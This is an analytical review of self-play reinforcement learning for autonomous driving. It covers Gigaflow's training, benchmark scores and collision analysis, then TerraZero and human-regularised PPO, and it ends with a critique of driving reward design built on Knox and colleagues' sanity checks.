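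To test which weights changed the driving most, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of weights, let the policy drive nuPlan scenes with each, and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained most of the variation, followed by how close the car had to come to its goal and how strongly it was weighted towards the middle of the lane. For example, a driver weighted towards keeping right chose the left-hand lane, where it could stay further from the road's edge. Neither the collision weight nor the red-light weight was among the top six. Much of the variety in these scenes therefore came from where the car drove, and less from how much risk it took, although risk would matter more in scenes with more conflict.

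### Learning from one step in five

Most simulated driving is as uneventful as recorded driving, and the critic soon predicts its return accurately, so most advantages are close to zero. Prioritised replay addresses this by choosing which scenes to drive. Gigaflow instead drives every scene and then discards the individual steps from which the policy would learn little, a method Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call advantage filtering.

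The advantage estimate starts from how much better each step turned out than the critic expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It then adds the surprises that follow, with less weight on later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.95. In each batch, the algorithm finds the largest advantage, ignoring its sign, and updates a moving average of these maxima. It then discards every step whose advantage is smaller than 1% of that average.

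Suppose the largest advantage was 4 in the first batch and 2 in the second. The new maximum has a weight of 0.25, so the moving average is $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 4 = 3.5$ and the threshold is 0.035. A step with an advantage of 0.02 is discarded, while one with −0.5 is kept because the network can learn from it what to avoid. The threshold adjusts to the size of the rewards, so nobody has to set it by hand.

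The filter removed about 80% of steps on average and more than 90% early in training. Because calculating gradients takes much more computation than simulation, this made training 2.3 times faster, raising its speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. In a comparison using about a third of the computation of the full training run, the version without filtering levelled off at a much lower score on one CARLA suite, and in self-play it failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

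### How much driving each skill took

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km. At 7.2 million km an hour, this takes 222 hours, or just over nine days. At less than $5 per million km, it costs under $8,000. That covers only the final run, not the many other policies the team trained during development. The distance is the total for all road users, who average about 19 km/h, so the paper's 9,500 years of driving experience are also a total.

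To see when each skill appeared, the team blocked several highway lanes so that all the cars had to merge into one. The training times below are estimates based on 4.4 billion steps an hour.

| Steps of training | Approximate time | Driving at the blocked highway |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.4 minutes | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | 14 minutes | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
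| 5 billion | 1.1 hours | Cars begin to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | 2.3 hours | Cars sometimes merge from the leftmost lane |
| 100 billion | 23 hours | All cars get through reliably |

A second test closed roads so that three streams of traffic had to merge into one without traffic lights. At first, only the cars turning right succeeded. Cars making unprotected left turns and U-turns succeeded later, and all the cars succeeded reliably only at the end of the run, after a trillion steps. Basic driving took minutes to learn, while negotiation between many cars took days. In both tests every car ran the same policy, so the results show how well copies of one policy cooperate.

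The finished policy can also change its route, although it has no separate planning or search module. When the researchers placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead, the car took another way to its goal. In another test, a narrow car squeezed past an obstacle, a compact car made a U-turn and a larger one made a three-point turn.

### Results on three public test suites

The team tested one policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training it on any of them, which researchers call zero-shot testing.

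| Test | Best earlier specialist | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official testing routes | 90 ± 0 | 93 ± 1 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 ± 9 | 99 ± 1 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 ± 1 | 92 ± 2 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 92.2 | 93.8 ± 0.1 |
| Waymax, unofficial combined score | 94.3 | 99.16 ± 0.01 |

The specialist on all three CARLA suites is a hand-written expert program that, like Gigaflow, gets the exact positions of other road users. The team ran both in the same set-up. Gigaflow's lead is clearest on Longest6. On the LAV routes, the expert's score varied so much that the seven-point gap could be luck. The paper's main CARLA result, 94.7 for Gigaflow against 88.3 for the expert, is the average of the three suites.

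On nuPlan, Gigaflow beat the best earlier planner by only 1.6 points. It made more progress and braked more comfortably, and the two had the same score for time to collision.

The combined Waymax score is

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{distance driven}}{\text{distance the human drove}},\,1\right) \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{failed drives}}{\text{all drives}}\right)$$

The formula as printed counts a drive as failed only if the car both collides and leaves the road, but the reported scores fit a rule that counts either fault as a failure. The score for the specialist, a behaviour-cloning policy, may be slightly too low, because the team assumed that none of its drives had both faults. Correcting this could add at most 1.1 points, so Gigaflow would still lead by a wide margin.

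These are strong results for a policy trained without human driving data or real maps. But the researchers could see benchmark scores while developing the system, and they report that fixing bugs improved those scores. Their design choices may therefore be slightly tuned to the benchmarks, even though the network was not trained on them.

### Who caused the remaining collisions?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched every collision on nuPlan and Waymax and judged its cause.

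| Cause | nuPlan, 1,118 scenes | Waymax, 44,097 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap at the start, or sensor noise | 9 | 78 |
| Unavoidable behaviour by other road users | 6 | 104 |
| Gigaflow at fault | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 187 |

In four of the nuPlan collisions, a replayed pedestrian walked into Gigaflow's car while it was stopped or trying to get out of the way. In Waymax, some of the other cars swerved into it. Even the recorded human drives show a collision in 0.61% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Few of those drivers can really have crashed, so most of these collisions are probably due to errors in the recorded positions and outlines.

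On CARLA, the team attributes 33% of infractions to gridlock among the simulator's own traffic, 20% to pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road, and 16% to imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights. The remaining 31% have no stated cause.

The team judged its own driver, but it published videos of every infraction, so others can check its decisions. Some are open to dispute. A driver who slows down near a child on the pavement, as a careful human does, may avoid a collision that looks unavoidable once the child is in the road.

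### How human is the driving?

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how well a model reproduces real traffic. The model simulates the next eight seconds of a recorded scene many times, and the score depends on how likely the real outcome is, judging by those simulations. Gigaflow scored 0.62, better than several models trained on human driving.

Gigaflow's score makes its driving look more human than it is, because a model in which nobody moves scores 0.50 and recorded human driving scores only 0.72. Gigaflow is about halfway between the two, while the best model in the comparison, at 0.66, is about 70% of the way to the human score. Gigaflow's collision score is almost identical to the stationary model's (both 0.947), because the recorded drivers rarely crash either. Its speeds are much less realistic, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.56 for the recordings.

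For this test, the researchers also controlled the pedestrians with a simple rule instead of the Gigaflow policy and added small random errors to the simulated positions to imitate sensor noise. These errors raised the score by two points.

### The claim of 17.5 years between incidents

The paper reports that a Gigaflow driver travels over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it collides or leaves the road. The team measured this in self-play, with settings that made the traffic safer than in training.

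| Setting | Training | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Road users in each world | 1–150 | 50 |
| Length and width | 0.8–7 m by 0.8–3 m | 2–5.5 m by 1.5–2.5 m |
| Collision weight | Random, 0–3 | 3 for everyone |
| Red-light weight | Random, 0–1 | 1 for everyone |
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Neighbours each driver can see | 20 | 40 |
| Random errors in how the car moves | Yes | No |
| Traffic lights | Random phases, some missing | CARLA's normal system |
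| Size of vehicles as drivers perceive it | True size | 10 cm larger on each side |

The other drivers were all careful copies of the same policy. The minimum size excluded anything as small as a pedestrian or a bicycle, and the drivers had the exact positions of their neighbours.

The paper quotes one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers and one crash per 24,800 km in a San Francisco study. Gigaflow's 3 million km is 3.6 and 121 times these distances, respectively, but these ratios are meaningless as measures of relative safety because people share the road with drunk drivers, cyclists and drivers who use different conventions, and cope with rain, glare and blocked views. The definitions also differ in a way that biases the comparison against Gigaflow, since its count includes every contact, while the police never hear about many small collisions.

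Gigaflow's collision rate depends heavily on its surroundings, as the Waymax results show. Waymax's 44,097 eight-second scenes total 98 hours, and Gigaflow was at fault in five collisions, or about one every 20 hours. Those scenes are probably harder than average driving, and the simulated traffic sometimes behaves strangely, so this rate isn't an estimate of safety on real roads either. The 17.5-year figure is good evidence that the policy can run a stable traffic simulation, which is how Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present it.

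### Removing the simulator's own errors

When real mistakes are this rare, false incidents caused by simulator errors can outnumber them. If a driver causes one incident every 3 million km and a bug produces a false one every 100,000 km, about 30 out of 31 recorded incidents will be false. The bug also affects training, because the policy loses points for driving correctly.

Many of the remaining off-road events in Gigaflow came from gaps in the map between neighbouring lanes, some less than a millimetre wide. A car whose corner landed in such a gap counted as off the road. The team fixed this by treating any point within 15 cm of the road surface as on the road.

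A car travelling at 20 m/s moves six metres in one training step, so it could pass through the corner of another car between two collision checks. Gigaflow therefore traces the paths of each car's corners between steps and tests whether those paths cross the other car's outline.

Finding these errors took a lot of human work. The researchers repeatedly trained policies to a high standard, watched videos of the remaining crashes and worked out whether bad driving or faulty code had caused them. They built tools to reproduce rare events exactly, and a simplified, single-car version of the simulator that could train a policy in under 20 minutes. They kept retraining policies from scratch in such versions to catch new faults. Self-play removed the need for human driving data, but people still had to recognise when a crash was not the driver's fault.

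### Limits of the study

All the work took place in simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can make claims about self-play policies in the physical world until someone transfers them to real vehicles. Differences in tyres, brakes and delays could matter.

The study also leaves out most of perception, although it adds some noise to the policy's inputs and removes some information from them. In *Pictura*, Yin (2026) explains that self-play needs a fast simulator, which limits what the simulator can show the driver. Rendering realistic images for thousands of simulated worlds would take far more computing, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect it to become feasible within a few years. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since reported training drivers through large-scale self-play on simple rendered images.

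Another open question is whether training should use human data again. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest that combining self-play with recorded driving could make policies more robust and help them transfer to real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Erratic drivers and random weights may not be enough to stop a policy from relying on its copies. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, policies built on Gigaflow's ideas relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

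## Do self-taught drivers hold up in other tests and among people?

Gigaflow's results come from one team, which built the simulator, trained the policy and judged its remaining collisions. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues published TerraZero, a second large self-play system that borrows Gigaflow's main reward terms and its reward conditioning. Like Gigaflow, it learns without recorded human driving, so it is a useful check on whether the approach works for another team.

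### What TerraZero adds to self-play

Gigaflow used only synthetic maps. For its nuPlan tests, TerraZero trained on real road layouts from nuPlan's own four cities and ignored the traffic recorded there. The simulator builds a new scene for each 25.6-second episode:

1. Place a random number of cars on the lanes, sometimes more than the recording contained.
2. Choose a destination for each car by following connected lanes forward, and hide it from about 30% of the cars, which then have to follow the road.
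3. Draw each car's size and reward weights at random, and multiply its limits on acceleration, steering and speed by factors between 0.5 and 1.5.
4. Add road users that follow scripts.

Wu and colleagues added scripted cars, pedestrians and cones to keep the policy from relying on copies of itself, since a scripted car never learns to cooperate with it. Some scripted cars use the IDM formula in a normal, assertive or cautious style, and may change style partway through. Others simulate several possible paths and take the one that scores best. Pedestrians cross in groups or away from crossings, and cones close lanes.

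TerraZero is also faster than earlier simulators. Wu and colleagues measured it at 2.8 million agent-steps per second on eight graphics processors, a little over twice Gigaflow's 1.2 million. Their comparison suggests a larger lead because it lists Gigaflow at 530,000, its speed before advantage filtering increased it.

### How good are its scores?

Val14 is a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, used here with reactive traffic. InterPlan changes nuPlan scenes to create rarer situations, such as construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and overtaking against oncoming traffic. Its official version has 80 scenes.

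| Planner | How it works | Val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | Self-play with scripted traffic | 94.19 | 70.87 |
| Gigaflow | Self-play | 93.8 | Not reported |
| SPDM, 15 candidate paths | Hand-written rules | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| SPDM, 60 candidate paths | Hand-written rules | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning with a simple reward | 90.60 | Not reported |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |

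TerraZero's lead over Gigaflow on val14 is tiny, equal to four or five of the 1,118 scenes going from zero to a perfect score. TerraZero had fewer at-fault collisions and kept safer distances, while Gigaflow made slightly more progress. TerraZero's lead over CaRL is uncertain because *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi, lists CaRL at 93.12 on the same test.

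The InterPlan result is more impressive. A lead of 7.2 points on 80 scenes could come from only six of them, but TerraZero also scored 71.31 on a larger set of 335 scenes, where the best other planner with a reported score reached 61.82. TerraZero avoided at-fault collisions in about 95% of these scenes and lost points mostly by not getting far enough along the route, scoring only 67 for progress.

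TerraZero's training scenes contain the same kinds of hazard as this test, and Wu and colleagues credit this practice for the score. The result is good evidence that a designer can prepare a driver for rare events by scripting events of the same kind, but it doesn't show how the driver would handle a rare event that nobody thought to script.

Wu and colleagues also claim, with the caveat "to our knowledge", that TerraZero is the first policy trained exclusively by large-scale self-play to beat the specialised planners on val14. Their own table contradicts this, since Gigaflow's score of 93.8 beats every rule-based, hybrid and imitation planner listed, the best of which scores 92.96. "Exclusively" is also generous, given how many scripted road users are in the training scenes.

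Wu and colleagues claim that TerraZero is the first fully learned policy to lead both val14 and InterPlan. This is consistent with the published scores, but Gigaflow and CaRL have no published InterPlan scores. Wu and colleagues also criticise SPDM because no single setting does well on both tests, yet while TerraZero uses one network for both, they chose its reward and handling inputs separately for each. They do not report how it scores with the same inputs on both tests.

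In a smaller experiment, five policies were trained on different maps and each was tested on maps from the other sources. The choice of training maps hardly affected average safety scores, which ranged from 0.722 to 0.740. The policy trained on only five synthetic CARLA towns scored lowest. A policy trained only in American cities drove on the left in Singapore and scored about the same for realism there (0.747) as one whose training included Singapore (0.748). The policy's input gives the direction of each lane, so it can drive on the correct side just by following lanes. Each score is based on only about 100 scenes.

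### Open simulators and the value of more roads

Much of this research outside companies runs on two open simulators, GPUDrive and PufferDrive. Both start from scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and the policy receives positions and outlines instead of images. GPUDrive's makers reported about a million steps per second with very large batches. Wu and colleagues tested it on a consumer graphics card with settings they consider realistic and measured only 11,000 agent-steps per second, compared with 320,000 for PufferDrive and 560,000 for TerraZero. These measurements come from a competitor, although Cornelisse and colleagues report a similar 390,000 for PufferDrive on a newer card.

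Wu and colleagues describe PufferDrive as a simulator for vehicles only. They may be describing an earlier release, because Cornelisse and colleagues use version 2.0 to control pedestrians and cyclists too. Members of the same group had already used self-play at scale in a 2025 study, *Building Reliable Sim Driving Agents by Scaling Self-Play*, which *DriveZero* credits with producing reliable simulated road users.

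In their 2026 paper, Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of recorded scenes that supplied the roads, starting positions and destinations for self-play. They then tested the drivers on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths among 10,000 held-out scenes. After training on 10 scenes, a driver caused a collision in 46.2% of its test drives. The rate fell to 29.9% with 100 scenes, 7.6% with 1,000 and 4.1% with 10,000, but was no lower with 50,000, at 4.9%.

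TerraZero's success with five synthetic towns is compatible with this, because a town has many junctions and TerraZero places cars anywhere on its roads. PufferDrive instead starts cars at their recorded starting positions in Waymo scenes, each of which covers a small area.

### Do the competing drivers help?

TerraZero mixes copies of the policy with scripted traffic. Wu and colleagues report no run that leaves either out, so the scores don't show which of the two made the driver good.

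The Xiaomi team's planner, DriveRL, is more direct evidence that a driver can reach the top of this test without ever meeting another learner. In its standard form, it is the only learner on the road. The other cars replay a recording in about half the scenes and follow a version of IDM in the rest. DriveRL scored 94.25 on val14 to TerraZero's 94.19, a difference of less than one scene. With a short search over possible actions before each move, it scored 94.53.

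The team also trained a self-play version, in which the policy controlled some of the surrounding cars. They report that self-play brought only a small benefit on nuPlan, and they attribute this to the test's reactive cars, which use IDM, so the test doesn't reward a driver for understanding more natural behaviour. This explanation is plausible, since standard DriveRL trains among the same kind of traffic that it meets in the test, while a self-play driver has to learn to deal with more complicated road users that val14 doesn't contain.

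Xiaomi nevertheless uses self-play for the version it puts in real cars, because replayed and rule-based traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do. That is a reasonable choice, but nuPlan can't test whether it is the right one.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained some drivers among replayed human traffic and others by self-play, and each kind did best in the traffic it had trained in. The drivers trained on replays caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of test drives among recorded people, but in 0.8–1.2% when copies of themselves controlled every car. The best self-play drivers caused collisions in 0.6–0.7% of drives among recorded people, and collided in at most 0.2% among copies of themselves. The choice of test traffic is therefore very important, and none of the tests so far has included a person who can respond to the AI driver.

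### Why copies can learn the wrong convention

In the earlier example of two cars at a narrow gap, the car that goes first gains 3 points, the car that yields to it gains 2, and both get 0 if neither goes. If each driver loses 100 points in a crash instead of 10, the game still has two stable outcomes, one for each order. When the drivers have no way to agree on who goes first, the only balanced behaviour is now for each to go once in 35 meetings. Crashes are then very rare, but both cars wait 94% of the time.

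Suppose people avoid this waiting by letting the car on the right go first. Drivers trained among copies of themselves never encounter this rule and may learn the opposite one. At the start of training they act at random and crash often, so they all learn to yield. Going earns more reward than yielding only when the other car goes less than once in 35 meetings. If cars on the right happen to become that cautious first, cars on the left begin to benefit from going, which gives cars on the right even more reason to yield. The copies then settle on "left goes first". With different random numbers at the start, they could have settled on the human rule.

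Either rule earns the copies an average of 2.5 points per car, so neither the training reward nor a test among copies can show which rule they learned. When a copy meets a person who follows the other rule, the average drops to −50. If the person is on the right, both go and each loses 100 points. If the person is on the left, both wait and get nothing.

Real drivers can see each other slow down, so most mistakes would end in hesitation instead of a crash. The difficulty remains, though, because a reward for safe arrival alone leaves a lot unspecified. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a driver could earn it while driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Designers can penalize such obvious faults, as the Gigaflow team did for driving against the lane. But Gigaflow's reward has no term for who goes first at a junction without lights, and writing one for every such custom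 would be a lot of work.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues use human data to break the tie between conventions. They first train a network by behaviour cloning on 200 Waymo recordings of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. They then freeze this network, which they call the anchor, and train a new policy by self-play from random weights. The reward is only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A second term in the training objective keeps the policy close to the anchor:

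$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

Training minimises this sum. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO loss, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $o$ is an observation from the policy's own driving. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's:

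$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the anchor goes with probability 0.9 when it is on the right. A policy that has learned the opposite rule and goes with probability 0.01 has a divergence of 3.8, while one that goes with probability 0.99 has a divergence of 0.14. So the policy is penalized much more for reversing the choice of the people it learned from than for being more decisive than they are.

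The anchor doesn't have to drive well. Trained on 30 minutes of data, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes among recorded people. The policy trained with its help did so in 96.8%. That policy learned its skill through 20 billion steps of self-play, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The idea came partly from research on the board game Diplomacy, where keeping a program close to human play made it a better partner for people. Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky applied it to driving in 2024 as human-regularised PPO. According to the newer paper, the method improved coordination with recorded drivers, but its simulator ran at only 2,000 steps per second. Training on 200 scenes for 140 million steps took five days. PufferDrive could now simulate that many steps in about six minutes. In a comparison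 that Wu and colleagues reproduce, human-regularised PPO scored 0.716 for the realism of its cars, barely more than plain PPO's 0.710.

The effect is bigger in the new experiment. The table gives results for 10,000 unseen scenes in which the policy drives one car and all other road users follow recorded paths.

| Human driving used | Collisions caused by the policy | All collisions | Left the road | Success |
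|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With half an hour of human driving data, the policy caused a third as many collisions, but it left the road more than twice as often, so its overall success rate stayed the same. Ten minutes of data made the policy worse overall. SMART, an imitation model trained on the whole Waymo collection, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Its success rate was only 65%, but comparing success rates is unfair because SMART had learned to predict movement, not to reach a destination.

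The remaining collisions also seem to have been gentler. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, was 23.3% without human data and 2.0% with it. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 213 and 62 collisions the paper counts, so they probably cover only some of them.

Part of the improvement came from slowing down. Drivers trained with human data took an average of 6.4 seconds to reach their destination, compared with 3.8 seconds for those trained without it. The only reward comes at the end and is discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so arriving 2.6 seconds later reduces its value by 23%. Plain self-play therefore trains drivers to hurry, and the human data counteracts this. A driver that hurried less would cause fewer collisions even if it had learned nothing about human conventions. Gigaflow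 and TerraZero discourage some of this hurrying through comfort penalties, but Cornelisse and colleagues didn't include a driver trained with such penalties in their comparison.

The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of what the policy learned from people. Self-play used up to 50,000 Waymo scenes, spanning 125 hours of traffic, and took each car's starting position and destination from the recordings. This data is much easier to collect than clean recordings of driving, but it still gives the policy information about where people were and where they went. The 30 minutes of driving came from Waymo's own expert drivers, who may be more careful than most.

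Driving can be made to look human with or without human data. Adding human data raised the score of Cornelisse and colleagues' drivers on the Waymo realism test from 0.680 to 0.725, and using more than 30 minutes of it made no further difference. TerraZero's cars scored 0.740 with no human data, almost the same as the 0.741 of SPACeR, which uses a reference model trained on recorded driving. The scores of 0.725 and 0.740 aren't strictly comparable because they cover different selections of scenes and road users. TerraZero did less well with pedestrians and cyclists, scoring 0.688 against SPACeR's 0.729.

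### Can a recording test coordination?

A recorded person has already decided whether to go or yield. In the crossing game, a policy that always waits would never crash into them, even if it had learned nothing about human conventions. The test can't show whether the person would have made room for a car that edged forward, or whether two polite drivers would have got stuck waiting for each other.

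The test also favours drivers that stay near the path of the car they replace, because the people in the recording reacted to that car. If the policy arrives two seconds early, a van may turn into a space that was empty in the recording but now contains the policy's car. Drivers trained without human data were on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded car, compared with 5.6 metres for those trained with it. The Xiaomi team guards against such mismatches in training by not letting a recorded car enter a scene late unless the policy's car is within five metres of where the original was.

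Cornelisse and colleagues reduce the problem by counting a collision against the policy only if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. This excludes being hit from behind, but not every collision that happened because the policy was somewhere the human driver had not been. Some of the fall from 2.1% to 0.7% may therefore come from the policy staying closer to the recording rather than coordinating better.

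They also tested the drivers among IDM cars, which do react. These are the results for the 200 most interactive scenes:

| Human driving used | Collisions caused among recorded people | Collisions caused among IDM cars | Success among IDM cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 89.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 90.8% |

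Human data helped much less here, and the difference between no data and three hours was well within the statistical error. This fits the suspicion that replay exaggerates the benefit, but IDM is a poor test too, since its cars keep to the middle of their lane and don't follow any human customs that a driver could use. On val14, even the recorded human drives score 80.32 when IDM controls the other cars, compared with 93.53 when everyone else is also a recording.

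Tests against recorded traffic can still expose some bad drivers. If a policy runs into someone who was driving normally, and the scene still makes sense, it has failed at something a person would expect of it. Passing is weaker evidence, and Cornelisse and colleagues accept that nobody knows how well these tests predict behaviour on the road. The paper doesn't include two experiments that would be more direct. One would pair policies from separate training runs, which would reveal private conventions without any human data. The other would put people in a driving simulator with the policies.

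## What does a driving reward commit its designer to?

Cornelisse and colleagues' drivers gain 1 point for arriving and lose 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Without discounting, a driver that crashes on 49% of its trips and completes the rest averages slightly above zero, while a car that never sets off scores zero. The reward ranks a very dangerous driver above a parked car, which nobody intended. Every reward function implies trade-offs like this, and designers often don't work them out.

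### The usual terms

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Some groups cover several terms, each with its own weakness.

| Term | Common forms | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Points for distance, speed or arrival, or a small loss for every step that passes | Points for speed alone also reward driving away from the destination |
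| Collision | A fixed loss, or one that grows with speed | A fixed loss ignores how serious the crash is |
| Near miss | A loss when the time to collision falls below a threshold | Versions based on distance also punish harmless closeness |
| Leaving the road | A loss for touching the pavement, or an early end to the drive | Discourages swerving onto an empty verge in an emergency |
| Traffic rules | Losses for speeding or following too closely | Most rewards cannot relax one rule to satisfy a more important one |
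| Comfort | Losses for hard acceleration, jerk or sharp steering | Can discourage emergency braking |
| Lane keeping | A loss for distance from the lane centre or for changing lanes | Discourages making room for a cyclist |

In driving rewards, collision is the most common safety term and speed is the most common efficiency term, according to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021). Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose rewards leave out comfort.

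### Exchange rates

Most designers multiply each term by a weight and add the results:

$$R = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_1$ might be the kilometres driven and $x_2$ the number of collisions. The weights set an exchange rate between any two terms. With 1 point per kilometre and −50 per collision, a policy that collides once more but drives 51 km further gets a higher score.

The penalties for dangerous driving in published rewards can be startlingly small compared with the points for making progress. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, collected the full rewards of ten studies, partly by writing to the researchers. The 2017 CARLA study gave 1 point per metre of progress and took away 2 for driving entirely on the pavement, so two metres of progress made up for the penalty. By Knox and colleagues' account, a collision that destroyed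 the car took away 0.00002 points, which the car could regain by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. CIRL, a driver from 2018, gained 60 points for each tenth of a second at 60 km/h and lost 100 for hitting a pedestrian, so at that speed it could make up the loss in a sixth of a second.

These figures leave out the points a car could no longer earn after a collision, which ended the drive in both studies. The full penalty for a crash therefore depended on how much of the route remained, and it was almost zero just before the destination.

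Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward in money, so that designers can use existing valuations. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, a manoeuvre that adds one chance in a million of killing someone costs $11.60. Passenger comfort and respect for the law are harder to price.

### The indifference point

Suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 10 points, a trip that ends in a crash earns −50, and staying parked earns 0. If the car crashes with probability $q$, its average score is

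$$10(1-q) - 50q = 10 - 60q$$

This is zero when $q = 1/6$. Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six, or less than once per 60 km. For any reward, this indifference point is

$$q^* = \frac{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

where each $G$ is the return of that kind of trip. Knox and colleagues assume that a crash happens halfway, so five complete trips and one half trip would give 55 km per crash instead of 60.

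The American average is one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, which here means one crash in 82,900 trips. The 82,899 successful trips earn 828,990 points, so for the reward to break even at that crash rate, the penalty for a crash must be about 829,000 points, over 16,000 times the original penalty.

### Why a realistic penalty can stop the car

Suppose a half-trained policy crashes on one trip in ten. With a crash penalty of 829,000, its average trip scores about −82,900, while parking scores 0. PPO then makes the policy less likely to take any action that sets the car moving. Once the car stands still, training has no examples of safe driving to learn from, so PPO can't find the better policy that would earn 10 points. The early version of Gran Turismo Sophy that pulled over to let everyone pass had a milder form of this problem.

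Even a policy that already drives as safely as people would learn slowly. Because crashes are rare and heavily penalized, its score has a standard deviation of about 2,900 points across trips. Estimating its average score to within 1 point would take about 8 million trips, or 83 million km. Gigaflow needs almost 12 hours to simulate that distance, and this would produce only one estimate for one policy. Gigaflow's advantage filter would also work badly, since one crash would raise the threshold so far that the filter discarded almost everything the driver could learn about comfort or progress.

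Knox and colleagues propose two ways to address this objection. Designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it as the policy improves. In the example, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has a higher expected reward for driving than for not driving if the penalty is below 90. For a policy that crashes on one trip in a thousand, the limit is 9,990. The final penalty then expresses what the designer wants, and the earlier ones only help the policy learn.

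### Eight checks for a reward

Knox and colleagues, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, developed eight sanity checks and published the journal version of their work in 2023. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of these papers for detailed study.

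1. Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly did something like this, and two more arguably did. None of the eight detailed cases among the 13 separated these extra terms from the true objective.
2. Mismatched preferences: the reward ranks two drives in an order that almost everyone would reject. People would rather leave a car parked than have it crash halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine rewards, and seven ranked the crash higher.
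3. Undesired risk tolerance: the indifference point allows far more crashes than people would accept, as in the example of one trip in six. All nine rewards failed. None demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.
4. Learnable loopholes: a trained driver keeps doing something undesirable because it pays, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic case in the papers. They did find a racing driver that stayed near the middle of the track, away from the fastest line, because its reward paid for that.
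5. Missing attributes: the reward ignores an outcome that matters. If it covers progress but not the passengers' experience, the car may accelerate and brake violently. Knox and colleagues give no count for this check.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms measure the same outcome. A reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs charges twice for the same dent. They give no count here either.
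7. Trial-and-error design: the designer trains a driver, watches it and adjusts the weights until it drives well. If it follows other cars too closely, for example, the designer might double the collision penalty and try again. The resulting weights may suit only that learning algorithm, that traffic and that length of training. All eight research groups that described their process had worked this way.
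8. Incomplete description: readers can't reconstruct the task. A loss of 0.1 per step means little unless the paper also gives the length of a step. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a drive.

### The crash rates the rewards implied

Under the seven rewards that failed the second check, driving scores higher than parking at any crash rate, even if every trip ends in a crash halfway. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet the safety standards of real roads.

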